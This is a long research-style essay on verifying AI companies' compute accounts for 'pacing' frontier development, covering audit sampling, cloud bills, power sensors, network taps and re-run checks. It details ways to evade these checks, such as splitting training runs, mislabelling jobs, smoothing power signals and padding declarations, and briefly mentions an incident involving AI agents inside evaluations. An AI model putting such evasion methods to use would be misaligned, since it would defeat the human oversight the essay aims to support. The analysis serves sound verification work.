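| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the workloads it watches |

Scheduler records at Meta and Alibaba show who ran a job and for how long, but rarely what it was for. An auditor with the code and data can judge a job's purpose without relying on its label. The links between jobs would also let the auditor trace a subagent's work.

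The links would have helped less with OpenAI's July incident, because the agents mostly worked inside evaluations that staff had launched. The agents' transcripts would have been in the database, but someone would have had to read them.

The log would also lack some customers' transcripts, because companies offer "zero data retention", under which they don't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, an auditor could see how many tokens the model processed, but not what the work was.

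### From jobs to percentages

The company then converts hours on different chips to a single unit. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of the database, one research job used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 H100s per GB200, that is about 243,000 H100-hours.

The choice of ratio can change the result even if every entry is true. Suppose a company reports that 15% of its compute went to capabilities research, all on GB200s, and that everything else ran on other chips. If the company's ratio was too low and a GB200 is really worth 3.5 H100s for that research, the true share is almost 20%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios so that outsiders could at least repeat the calculation with different ones.

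Next, AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training better models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

Finally, the company estimates how much compute was idle. Dean and Larsen give two example accounts with invented figures, one for a company that isn't pacing and one for a company that is.

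| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The second row is included because a company that trains on its customers' conversations is using customer service to build its next model. The 1% in the paced example is the 20% minus the 19%.

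The example account has no separate row for internal inference. It divides evaluations, coding agents and the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning between the two kinds of research. This makes the published account less useful for measuring how far AI has automated AI research. One of the 14 measures of automation that Chan and colleagues propose is how a company distributes its compute. They expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, because AI systems would do work that researchers used to do. Anyone reading only the example account would miss that shift, though it would be easy to find in the database.

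Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easier measures for companies to track. It still needs a classification system, which Dean and Larsen's second step would provide.

### Publishing and checking the account

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing an account every two weeks. Besides giving the percentages, it would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research.

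The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their compute accounts where false statements carry penalties. It would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with real penalties.

Financial disclosures would need to become much more detailed first. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call Anthropic's October filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances. But the filing does not give the amounts Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and as of 3 November the company had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to ask for more. Even if Anthropic disclosed what it pays each supplier, those figures would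 not show investors which projects used the chips.

Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company says and that there is no other compute. Confirming the first requires access to code, data and staff. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee. It added that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

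Outsiders have already done a limited version of the first part. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, quotes a METR report on AI research at Anthropic. Using data that aren't public, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress in late 2025. This shows that a developer will let an evaluator study its compute figures, but METR was explaining a trend, and a company trying to hide a project would be much harder to audit. The essay also points out that readers have to guess how much of the report to believe because they can't see the data. A published account endorsed by an auditor would have the same weakness unless the auditor explained what it had checked.

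### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures, such as having an auditor install sensors or rerun some of the logged jobs, could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate is for a future system, and nobody has measured the error at a real AI company.

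The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might really be using 15.9%. If it is 6% of the whole fleet, the same company might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of 6% of the fleet matters far more when the cap is tight, since it would add less than a tenth to the capabilities research of a company that reports 64%.

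The second reading is safer for judging diversion, because a hidden project can take chips from anywhere in the company. Applied to OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, that reading would give about 105,000 H100-equivalents.

In the paced example, 80% of the fleet is supposedly doing something other than capabilities research. To stay within that margin of 6% of the fleet, an auditor could miss false labels on no more than 7.5% of that compute, assuming the total is complete. In the example without pacing, only 34% of the fleet is outside capabilities research, so more than a sixth of it could have a false label before the error reached 6% of the fleet. Pacing thus makes cheating more tempting and requires the auditor to catch more of it.

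Compute missing from the total counts against the same margin. If a company leaves out chips equal to 3% of its fleet and uses them for capabilities research, the auditor can tolerate false labels on less than 4% of the rest.

The idle row alone could exceed the 6% margin, because it covers 7% of the fleet. A false idle entry can hide a running job, so an auditor who accepts the company's idle figure without inspecting any hardware can't honestly claim an error of 6%.

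Serving customers is an even larger source of uncertainty. If a fifth of the compute in that row of the paced example went to customers with zero data retention, the auditor could not read transcripts for about 10% of the fleet's work. Most of that work would surely be ordinary business, but the estimate of 6% would depend on confirming that some other way.

Dean and Larsen describe seven kinds of attack on the accounts, most of them on the logging. They are especially worried about two others, getting capabilities work done on compute outside the company and classifying such work as something else, because neither requires anyone to lie explicitly. They recommend that companies state plainly in each account that they are doing neither. *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, which would make outside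 compute less useful to them.

Some capabilities progress would come from accurately labelled safety research, so an auditor who checked every label would find no error. In August the AI Futures Project modelled a rule that left 5% of compute for capabilities research and reserved 25% for safety research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research, doubling the effective amount. Dean and Larsen's broader definition deals with this by counting work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, but only if the people classifying the work notice that it helps capabilities.

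### How much a sample of 30 projects would catch

Dean and Larsen would choose the 30 projects at random, with each project's chance proportional to the compute it used. A project with a tenth of the category's chip-hours would have a one in ten chance of being chosen at each draw. A company couldn't lower the chance of some part of a large project being drawn by splitting it into small ones, because the pieces would use the same total chip-hours.

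Suppose that mislabelled projects account for a share *f* of the compute in the category. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* independent draws include at least one is

**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

A reviewer who samples a mislabelled project still has to recognise that the label is false. If reviewers recognise a share *r* of the false labels they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *rf*)ⁿ. The third column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise half.

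| Share of the category's compute that is mislabelled | Chance that 30 draws include a mislabelled project | Chance of catching one if reviewers recognise half | Draws for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 29 |

Thirty draws would usually miss a small amount of mislabelling in non-capabilities research, but little compute would be involved, because the category takes only 4% of compute in the example without pacing. One percent of the category is 0.04% of the fleet, or about 700 H100-equivalents for a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

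In the paced example, the category takes 11% of the fleet, so a company that wanted to hide 6% of its fleet there would have to mislabel more than half of the category. The sample would almost certainly include a mislabelled project. Even if reviewers recognised only one false label in ten, they would have about an 81% chance of catching at least one false label.

An error of 6% would therefore have to come mostly from places the sample doesn't cover, such as customer service, idle chips or missing hardware. Auditors could instead sample from everything outside capabilities research, though this would still not detect chips missing from the total. In the paced example, 30 such draws would have a 90% chance of including some of the hidden compute, and a 68% chance of catching it if reviewers recognised half the false labels.

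Repeating the exercise every two weeks would make it more likely to sample small projects that continue for months. Ten accounts would supply 300 draws, enough for a 95% chance of including a project that takes 1% of the category throughout. Repetition would do less to help reviewers recognize such a project, because a description that fooled a reviewer in March would probably fool the same reviewer in May.

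The sample would also miss most diversion by staff, because Dean and Larsen don't sample capabilities research. They leave it out since a company that is pretending to pace has no reason to exaggerate it. But most experiments at an AI lab count as capabilities research, so an employee has good reason to hide a private project there by logging it as an ordinary experiment, as in the invented 300-chip example.

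A company could extend the method by sampling its capabilities projects too and asking a manager to confirm that somebody approved each one. If 64% of the 10,000-chip cluster were doing capabilities research, as in the example without pacing, the project's 300 chips would be 4.7% of that category, and thirty draws would have a 76% chance of including the project. Whether the reviewer recognised it would depend on records of approval, which Dean and Larsen do not include among the details they want companies to log.

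### Secrecy

Competitors would learn a lot from a fortnightly account. They could see how much compute a company used for research relative to serving customers, and perhaps when it had started a large training run. Descriptions of 30 projects might also reveal safety methods that the company had not yet published.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), consider such concerns manageable, though they discuss information on automated AI research in general rather than compute accounts in particular. They argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China are probably already familiar with technical trends across the industry. They concede that facts about a single company are more sensitive, but think the public interest in them outweighs that. Even so, they oppose legally requiring companies to publish this kind of information, and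 would limit legal duties to risk management.

Voluntary publication has a weakness here, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Lifland has a better answer to the secrecy objection. He argues that a limit can be enforced as long as an auditor can verify the accounts, even if the public never sees them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies.

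Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies confidentially tell governments how they distribute their compute, possibly as an industry-wide total. A total would protect secrets but be nearly useless for catching diversion. If five companies had equal fleets and one raised the share of its compute used for capabilities from 15% to 21%, the industry average would rise by only 1.2 percentage points, and nobody could tell which company was responsible.

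### Cost

Much of the logging should be affordable, since frontier companies probably track their compute closely already. Project reviewers would be an extra expense. If each of the 30 projects took one specialist a week to review, producing an account every two weeks would require 15 reviewers. At $500,000 a year each, they would cost $7.5 million a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the reviewers would add about 0.04% to the annual bill. Reviewing 300 projects each time would add about 0.4%.

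It would be harder to find 150 people who understand frontier research well enough to recognise a misleading description and whom the company trusts with its code. AI systems could do part of the work, as Dean and Larsen propose for the classification. But AI agents would also run many of the jobs being classified, so the auditor would need some evidence that the classifying AI was reliable.

A cap on capabilities research would burden a company far more than the accounts would. But whether to accept a cap is a question about pacing, and a company could publish accurate accounts without accepting one.

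### Unclear categories

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending "one of the many flawed mechanisms" for doing it. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply. They think the exact boundary doesn't matter much, as long as companies can't use the compute outside that boundary to make large advances in capabilities.

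That is a reasonable test for a rule, but it makes a published percentage hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each used 10% of their compute for research into why models make mistakes, which helps make models both safer and more capable. A company using Dean and Larsen's definition would count all of it as capabilities research, while one that classified projects by their main aim might count none. Their figures could then differ by 10% of the fleet, which is more than the 6% error, even if both reported honestly.

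The AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid much of this argument by making companies publish their safety research. A company would have little reason to do capabilities research on its safety compute, because it would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. But researchers might avoid using the company's best code in their experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the safety research less relevant. The project therefore suggested starting with a minimum of only 5% of compute, letting auditors approve redactions, and raising the minimum to about 25% if the arrangement worked.

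The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would draw the boundary more narrowly. It wants to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and to move resources away from those only after a company crosses a threshold. An auditor would have fewer jobs to classify, but would still need to see the others to confirm that none involved the specified kinds of research.

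Exemptions give companies a reason to relabel other work as exempt. The same problem arises under rules that depend on the size of a training run, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP limit in a US export framework from 2025, because a developer close to the limit benefits from leaving something out of the count. Relabelling is easier to spot if companies must still list exempt work in their accounts, with its chip-hours and the reason for the exemption. An auditor can then see how large the exemption has become and challenge individual entries. If exempt work is left out of the account, the auditor can't distinguish it from compute that the company is hiding.

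Other ways of pacing AI might not require separating safety research from capabilities research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block companies from using their newest models internally. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap on compute is about as good as this or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. But an auditor would still need compute accounts to enforce a ban on internal use, partly to confirm that work apparently done for customers wasn't the company's own research.

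## Checking a company's totals from outside: cloud bills, sensors and repeated runs

The auditor in Dean and Larsen's plan has to confirm that a company has included all its chips in its account. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so their suppliers already hold much of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Each supplier bills for the hardware it provides, so an auditor could add up the bills and compare the total with the developer's own figure for available chip-hours.

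### What a cloud provider knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) first set out this approach in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks keep records on their customers to help prevent money laundering. Part of that job is compute accounting, by which they mean estimating how much compute a customer has used on a particular cluster.

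A cloud provider can estimate how much computing a customer used by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed and the time the customer had them. It needs the number of chips and the hours for billing anyway, and a customer can hardly falsify them. For a more precise estimate, the provider can measure how busy the chips were or how much data moved between machines.

Even the simple calculation limits how large any single job can have been. The example company with 1,000 H100s could do at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, even with every chip running at its rated speed throughout, so no single job in that week can have been larger, whatever its label. The limit holds only if the auditor has the bills from every supplier, since a customer could split one job between two suppliers.

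Cloud bills can rule out a large training run by a small customer, but they rule out very little for a frontier developer. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 hours. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of that size. For a developer with that much computing power, the bills are useful mainly as an independent figure for the "available" side of the accounts.

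A bill doesn't show what the chips were doing, because providers don't normally look at customers' code or data. It may not show whether the chips were busy, either. If a company rents machines by the hour, an employee who starts extra machines for a private project raises the bill. But reserved machines cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, so a private training job there would probably leave the bill unchanged.

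Six providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues said they also collect data on power, network traffic or chip activity, often to improve their services. Software trained on such data from a research cluster distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real jobs are more varied than the experimental ones, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. On a cluster like Meta's larger one, which runs about 7,200 jobs a day, that rate would mean about 360 wrong labels daily.

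The auditor also has to know which chips a bill covers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the chips when a cloud company sells access to Claude, but OpenAI did not pay for them in similar arrangements before 2026. This kind of use would therefore have appeared in Anthropic's bills but not OpenAI's.

### When the developer owns the chips

Google and Meta mostly use their own hardware, so the "bill" for their AI labs is an internal record. Heim and colleagues want internal providers to have the same duties as outside ones, so that a company can't avoid those duties by supplying itself. That would ensure a record exists, but one chief executive could still give orders to both the people who use the chips and the people who count them.

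An auditor would have to start from chip purchases, electricity supply and a physical count instead. At Google, the auditor would still have to divide the total between DeepMind and everything else. If Google moved chips from its search engine to DeepMind without recording it, the company's total would stay the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic may become harder to check in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, both are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. An auditor could still get the sales records for those chips, but no supplier would meter their use by the hour.

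### Training runs split into pieces

A developer that wants to stay below a reporting threshold can divide a large training run into smaller jobs. This resembles structuring in banking, where customers split a large deposit to avoid a report to the authorities. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider three methods. A developer could train in consecutive stages, each starting from the weights saved by the previous one. It could also train on several accounts at once and exchange updates between them, or disguise training as something else.

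Their method first screens each job for its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. A job that exceeds the limit on any of these counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, so they suggest 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶. The method then adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total operations or the operations per second are too high, somebody inspects the customer.

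This requires much cooperation. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers record the necessary measurements, verify their customers' identities, and share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They would therefore set the limit on speed so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date.

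Many customers would exceed that limit. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP over three years takes only about 1,300 H100s at 40% utilisation, so every frontier developer would always be due for inspection. The method is better suited to finding an unknown developer among a cloud company's thousands of customers than to finding a hidden project inside OpenAI.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is probably feasible, but they did not test the method on real jobs. Their best argument is that disguises only add activity. A developer can surround a training run with fake internet traffic, but the run still has to perform its operations and use fast links. They accept an exception for training in which the parts hardly communicate. Experiments with models of up to a billion parameters have already cut communication about 500-fold, using four servers with eight AI chips each. Seferis and Fist expect even a 1,000-fold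 cut to leave visible traffic at frontier scale.

A lab could apply the same idea to its own scheduler's records, but it should add up each person's jobs over several weeks instead of using Seferis and Fist's rule. The hypothetical 300-chip project from earlier could run as 38 separate experiments, and the rule would not combine them because they never exchange data.

### Three ways to count with sensors

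If a company might falsify its records, an auditor needs instruments the company doesn't control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that monitoring built into the chip isn't enough, because software under the operator's control reads it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine whether rival states could check each other's large AI projects, and consider sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters. They describe three ways to compare total use with what the owner has declared.

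| Method | Total use | Use that declared jobs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × the best achievable utilisation) |
| Estimate operations | Operations estimated from power and other readings | Declared operations × the permitted amount of repetition |
| Match physical patterns | Hours in which chips were active | Hours whose power use or data traffic fits a declared job |

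In each case, the auditor subtracts the explained use from the total and looks at what is left.

The method that assumes chips work efficiently needs the simplest equipment, because a meter on each server's power supply can show when the chips are active. Its weakness is that actual utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s and the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the auditor will expect the run to use 2.8 million chip-hours. If the company diverted nothing but achieved only 40% utilisation, the run used 3.5 million, and the auditor would wrongly suspect that the other 0.7 million were diverted.

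If the auditor accepted 40% to avoid the false alarm, a company that secretly achieved 50% could hide 0.7 million chip-hours, enough to run the 300-chip project for nearly 14 weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest companies reach the assumed efficiency, though rival states might not welcome the help.

Estimating operations from power avoids this assumption but introduces others. The energy a chip needs per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. The same power reading may correspond to different numbers of operations in training and inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore derives a cautious upper limit on how much hidden computation could be consistent with a power trace, rather than trying to identify the job.

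### Operations done twice

Repeated work also complicates power readings. In training, a model processes some data in the forward pass. The backward pass then uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to adjust the model. Keeping all those results takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them, which adds operations without changing the trained model.

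A run that a company declares at 10²⁵ FLOP, counting each operation once, might therefore have needed 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the hardware. An auditor who estimates 1.5 × 10²⁵ from sensors can't treat the whole difference as evidence of cheating. But if the auditor always accepts repetition as the explanation, a company can repeat nothing and use the extra computation for another project.

The next table shows how much such a company could hide, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation.

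| Hardware operations permitted per declared operation | Operations it could hide | Chip-hours | How long the 300-chip project could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1.33 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | 23 weeks |
| 1.5 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | 35 weeks |

At a ratio of 1.5, a third of the operations the sensors detect could come from other work. If large training runs took 20% of a company's fleet, that third would equal 6.7% of the fleet, slightly more than the 6% total error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that share would be about 116,000 H100-equivalents.

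The ratio of 1.5 is an illustration, and an auditor could probably insist on a lower one. The forward pass takes about a third of the operations in a training step, so repeating all of it once gives a ratio of 1.33. A company that claimed 1.5 would have to explain what else it had repeated. Baker and colleagues consider banning repetition, but that would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the auditor could use a ratio of 1 for it.

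Re-running part of the training wouldn't show whether the original run repeated its work, because the results are the same either way. The company could run a version that repeats less work, then submit code that recalculates everything. Detailed power measurements might help, since the two versions' power use should vary differently over time. But Baker and colleagues caution that a company might find a way to do a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its physical pattern.

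### Can sensors recognise a disguised job?

Several 2026 experiments test whether physical patterns can reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from nine GPU models and correctly classified every new job that was undisguised. The researchers then tried disguises, including mixing training with 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much inference.

Hiding a job by dilution takes many extra chips. If those multiples refer to chip time, a training job that needs 300 chips would have to be spread over 6,300 at the highest dilution. An employee would struggle to get that many, but a company serving millions of customers already runs inference on far more.

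*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested readings that the operator can't alter. It used a separate current probe on one GPU's power supply to record 1,610 traces, including 680 from deliberate attempts to disguise the workload. One attempt hid training by making small updates to part of a model between long stretches of inference, which also slowed the training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the same problem with measurements from an Nvidia H200, including measurements of training hidden in a workload that the operator had declared as model serving.

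A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every GPU in a large fleet. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter, taking 20 readings a second. It assumes that everything between the chips and the meter, including any energy storage, passes the power signal through unchanged. A company could break that assumption by installing batteries that smooth out the signal.

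### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Electricity readings measure activity, but in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that totals alone can expose hidden AI work. This 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. The system is designed for use between rival governments and doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips.

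A device on the network cable, called a tap, copies the traffic and calculates hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The company stores the data, and only the hashes leave the building. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data. The company loads it into three sealed-off computer clusters on its own site, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared computation. A verdict is released only if all three clusters agree.

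If the company can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because a hardware fault or a wrong setting could also be the cause. Exact repetition depends on details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the model processed together. Cankaya argues that a company can record all of these with little overhead, and that only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference.

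The sample can be small because a cheat has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets rather than measured costs.

Network taps are easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve a model without exchanging much data with the rest of the data centre, so one tap can cover them. Training moves vast amounts of data across the whole cluster, so a tap would have to either surround the cluster or sample its fastest links. The draft's section on comparing recorded work with the chips' full capacity is also unfinished. The system could therefore show that declared work took place, but not yet how much capacity was left for other work.

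To check training, Baker and colleagues suggest using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a run. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If a run had 1,000 such intervals of equal length, repeating 30 would take about 3% of the original compute. If a tenth of the intervals were false, those 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false interval, by the same arithmetic as for Dean and Larsen's 30 projects.

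A company could instead join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the point where they join would be false, so checking a random sample of intervals would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running a low-compute test on every interval. A company might also pad its declaration with code it never ran, to explain chip-hours used for something else. Baker and colleagues consider this harder to catch than other kinds of padding, such as declaring the same job twice.

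Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed-off computers, because they let a company prove that it did a calculation without revealing the data. Generating them is still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run the pass itself in under a second.

### Testing whether a chip is free

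Another approach is to give a chip a task and time the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of task on two Nvidia GPUs, the small T4 and the much more powerful H100. One kind requires many guesses in parallel, another a long chain of steps in a fixed order, and a third the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in AI models. On the T4, a small language model running in the background slowed the guessing task, and a larger one slowed it more.

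The fourth task tests memory. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, requested a calculation that required reading that data. If the data had been moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer. In a separate test, running a model with 72 billion parameters on the same chip pushed some of the random data out, and the delay was easy to see.

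The memory test uses almost no extra power and barely slows other work, whereas the other three tests slow it noticeably because they run continuously. But the memory test takes up 60 GB, and an H100 usually has 80 GB, so only 20 GB is left for real work. A developer couldn't run it on chips that are serving or training large models.

The test could be very useful for chips that are supposed to be idle. In the example cluster of 10,000, the scheduler listed 190 chips as free, and an auditor could use the test to confirm that they were idle without seeing any of the company's code. Testing spares in the same way would make it harder to hide a project in the idle row of Dean and Larsen's public account. The test wouldn't work for the 500 chips listed as down for repair, because a broken chip can't respond and the company could pass off a working one as broken, so someone would have to inspect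 those chips in person.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the test gives a wrong result, which matters because the test runs so often. They waited up to two minutes between challenges, with an average of about one minute. If one test in a thousand gave a false alarm, 190 chips would produce more than 270 false alarms a day.

### What works now

Auditors could start collecting suppliers' bills, counting chips and reading electricity meters almost immediately. Most other methods still need development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that states can't yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that most of the methods it examines need years of research, but that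 inspectors with physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about interviews and whistleblower protection, which need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal group of accomplices.

These judgements assume a government determined to cheat. A company looking for diversion by its own staff has a much easier task. It can read its own code and data, so it doesn't need the sealed-off clusters. Most employees can change the code they run but not the meters, the monitoring software or the supplier's bill.

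| Check | When the company may be cheating | When an employee may be cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bill | Gives an independent total if the company rents its chips | Shows extra rented machines, but not misuse of reserved ones |
| Electricity meter | Needs protection against tampering and hidden power supplies | Shows activity on chips that someone has listed as idle |
| Monitoring on the chip | The company can falsify it | Most staff can't falsify it, but an administrator might |
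| Re-running samples | Needs computers that both sides trust | Works on the company's own computers |
| Recording network traffic | Needs taps that both sides can inspect | Preserves evidence that staff or agents might try to delete |

On-chip monitoring is the clearest example of a method that is too weak for a treaty but good enough for a company. A lab could already use it to find a training run that someone had logged as inference. Recorded traffic would be more useful against AI agents. If OpenAI had stored copies of the traffic where its agents couldn't reach them, and kept their hashes elsewhere, investigators could have recovered the message board that its security team erased in July 2026 and checked that nobody had altered it.

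Re-running a job confirms what the chips did, but a manager still has to say whether anyone approved it. If an employee logs a private project as an experiment and attaches the real code, the re-run will still reproduce the result.

An executive's reallocation of compute wouldn't appear in any of these measurements, but a company could arrange its billing to make it visible. For example, OpenAI could have rented the Superalignment team's chips under a separate account. The supplier's records would then have shown how much compute the account received each quarter, but not whether other teams were using it too.

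Another obstacle to using these schemes inside a company is that a diverted project may be too small for them to detect. Baker and colleagues set out to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, because a state would need that much computing power to break an agreement on frontier AI. A sensor system could meet that standard and still miss a 300-chip project.

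## What an undetected share of compute would be enough for

If the error in a company's whole compute account is about 6%, as Dean and Larsen hope, hundreds of 300-chip projects could go unnoticed in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. Whether a 6% error is good enough depends on what someone could do with the chips an auditor misses.

### From a share of the fleet to a training run

Take a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly OpenAI's at the end of 2025. One percent of it is 17,000 chips. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, or 20% of the 8-bit rate used earlier. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips would do

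17,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The 17,000 chips would reach that threshold in 17 days. It would take 170 days with 0.1% of the fleet (1,700 chips) and less than three days with 6% (102,000 chips).

By 2023, developers had trained several models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run with a known size is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Still, an insider who knew the company's current methods could probably train a much better model than GPT-4 with the same amount of compute.

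The answer also depends on utilisation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, on H100s, small models of ordinary design achieved 35.7% on average, while small models divided into 32 "experts", only some of which work on each piece of text, achieved 22.0%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for the main stage of training a small open model on older A100 chips, and as little as 8% for a later stage. The table applies some of these rates to the H100's 16-bit speed.

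| Utilisation | 0.1% of the fleet for 30 days | 1% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 35.7% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 22% | 9.6 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8% | 3.5 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 22% utilisation, the 1% share falls just short of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and reaches it a day later. At 8%, it needs almost three months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could give up to twice the rate in the table's top row. Utilisation can therefore change the result by a factor of five or more, but an auditor whose error is 6% could still miss a run of this size, because even at the lowest rate in the table a 6% share passes 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

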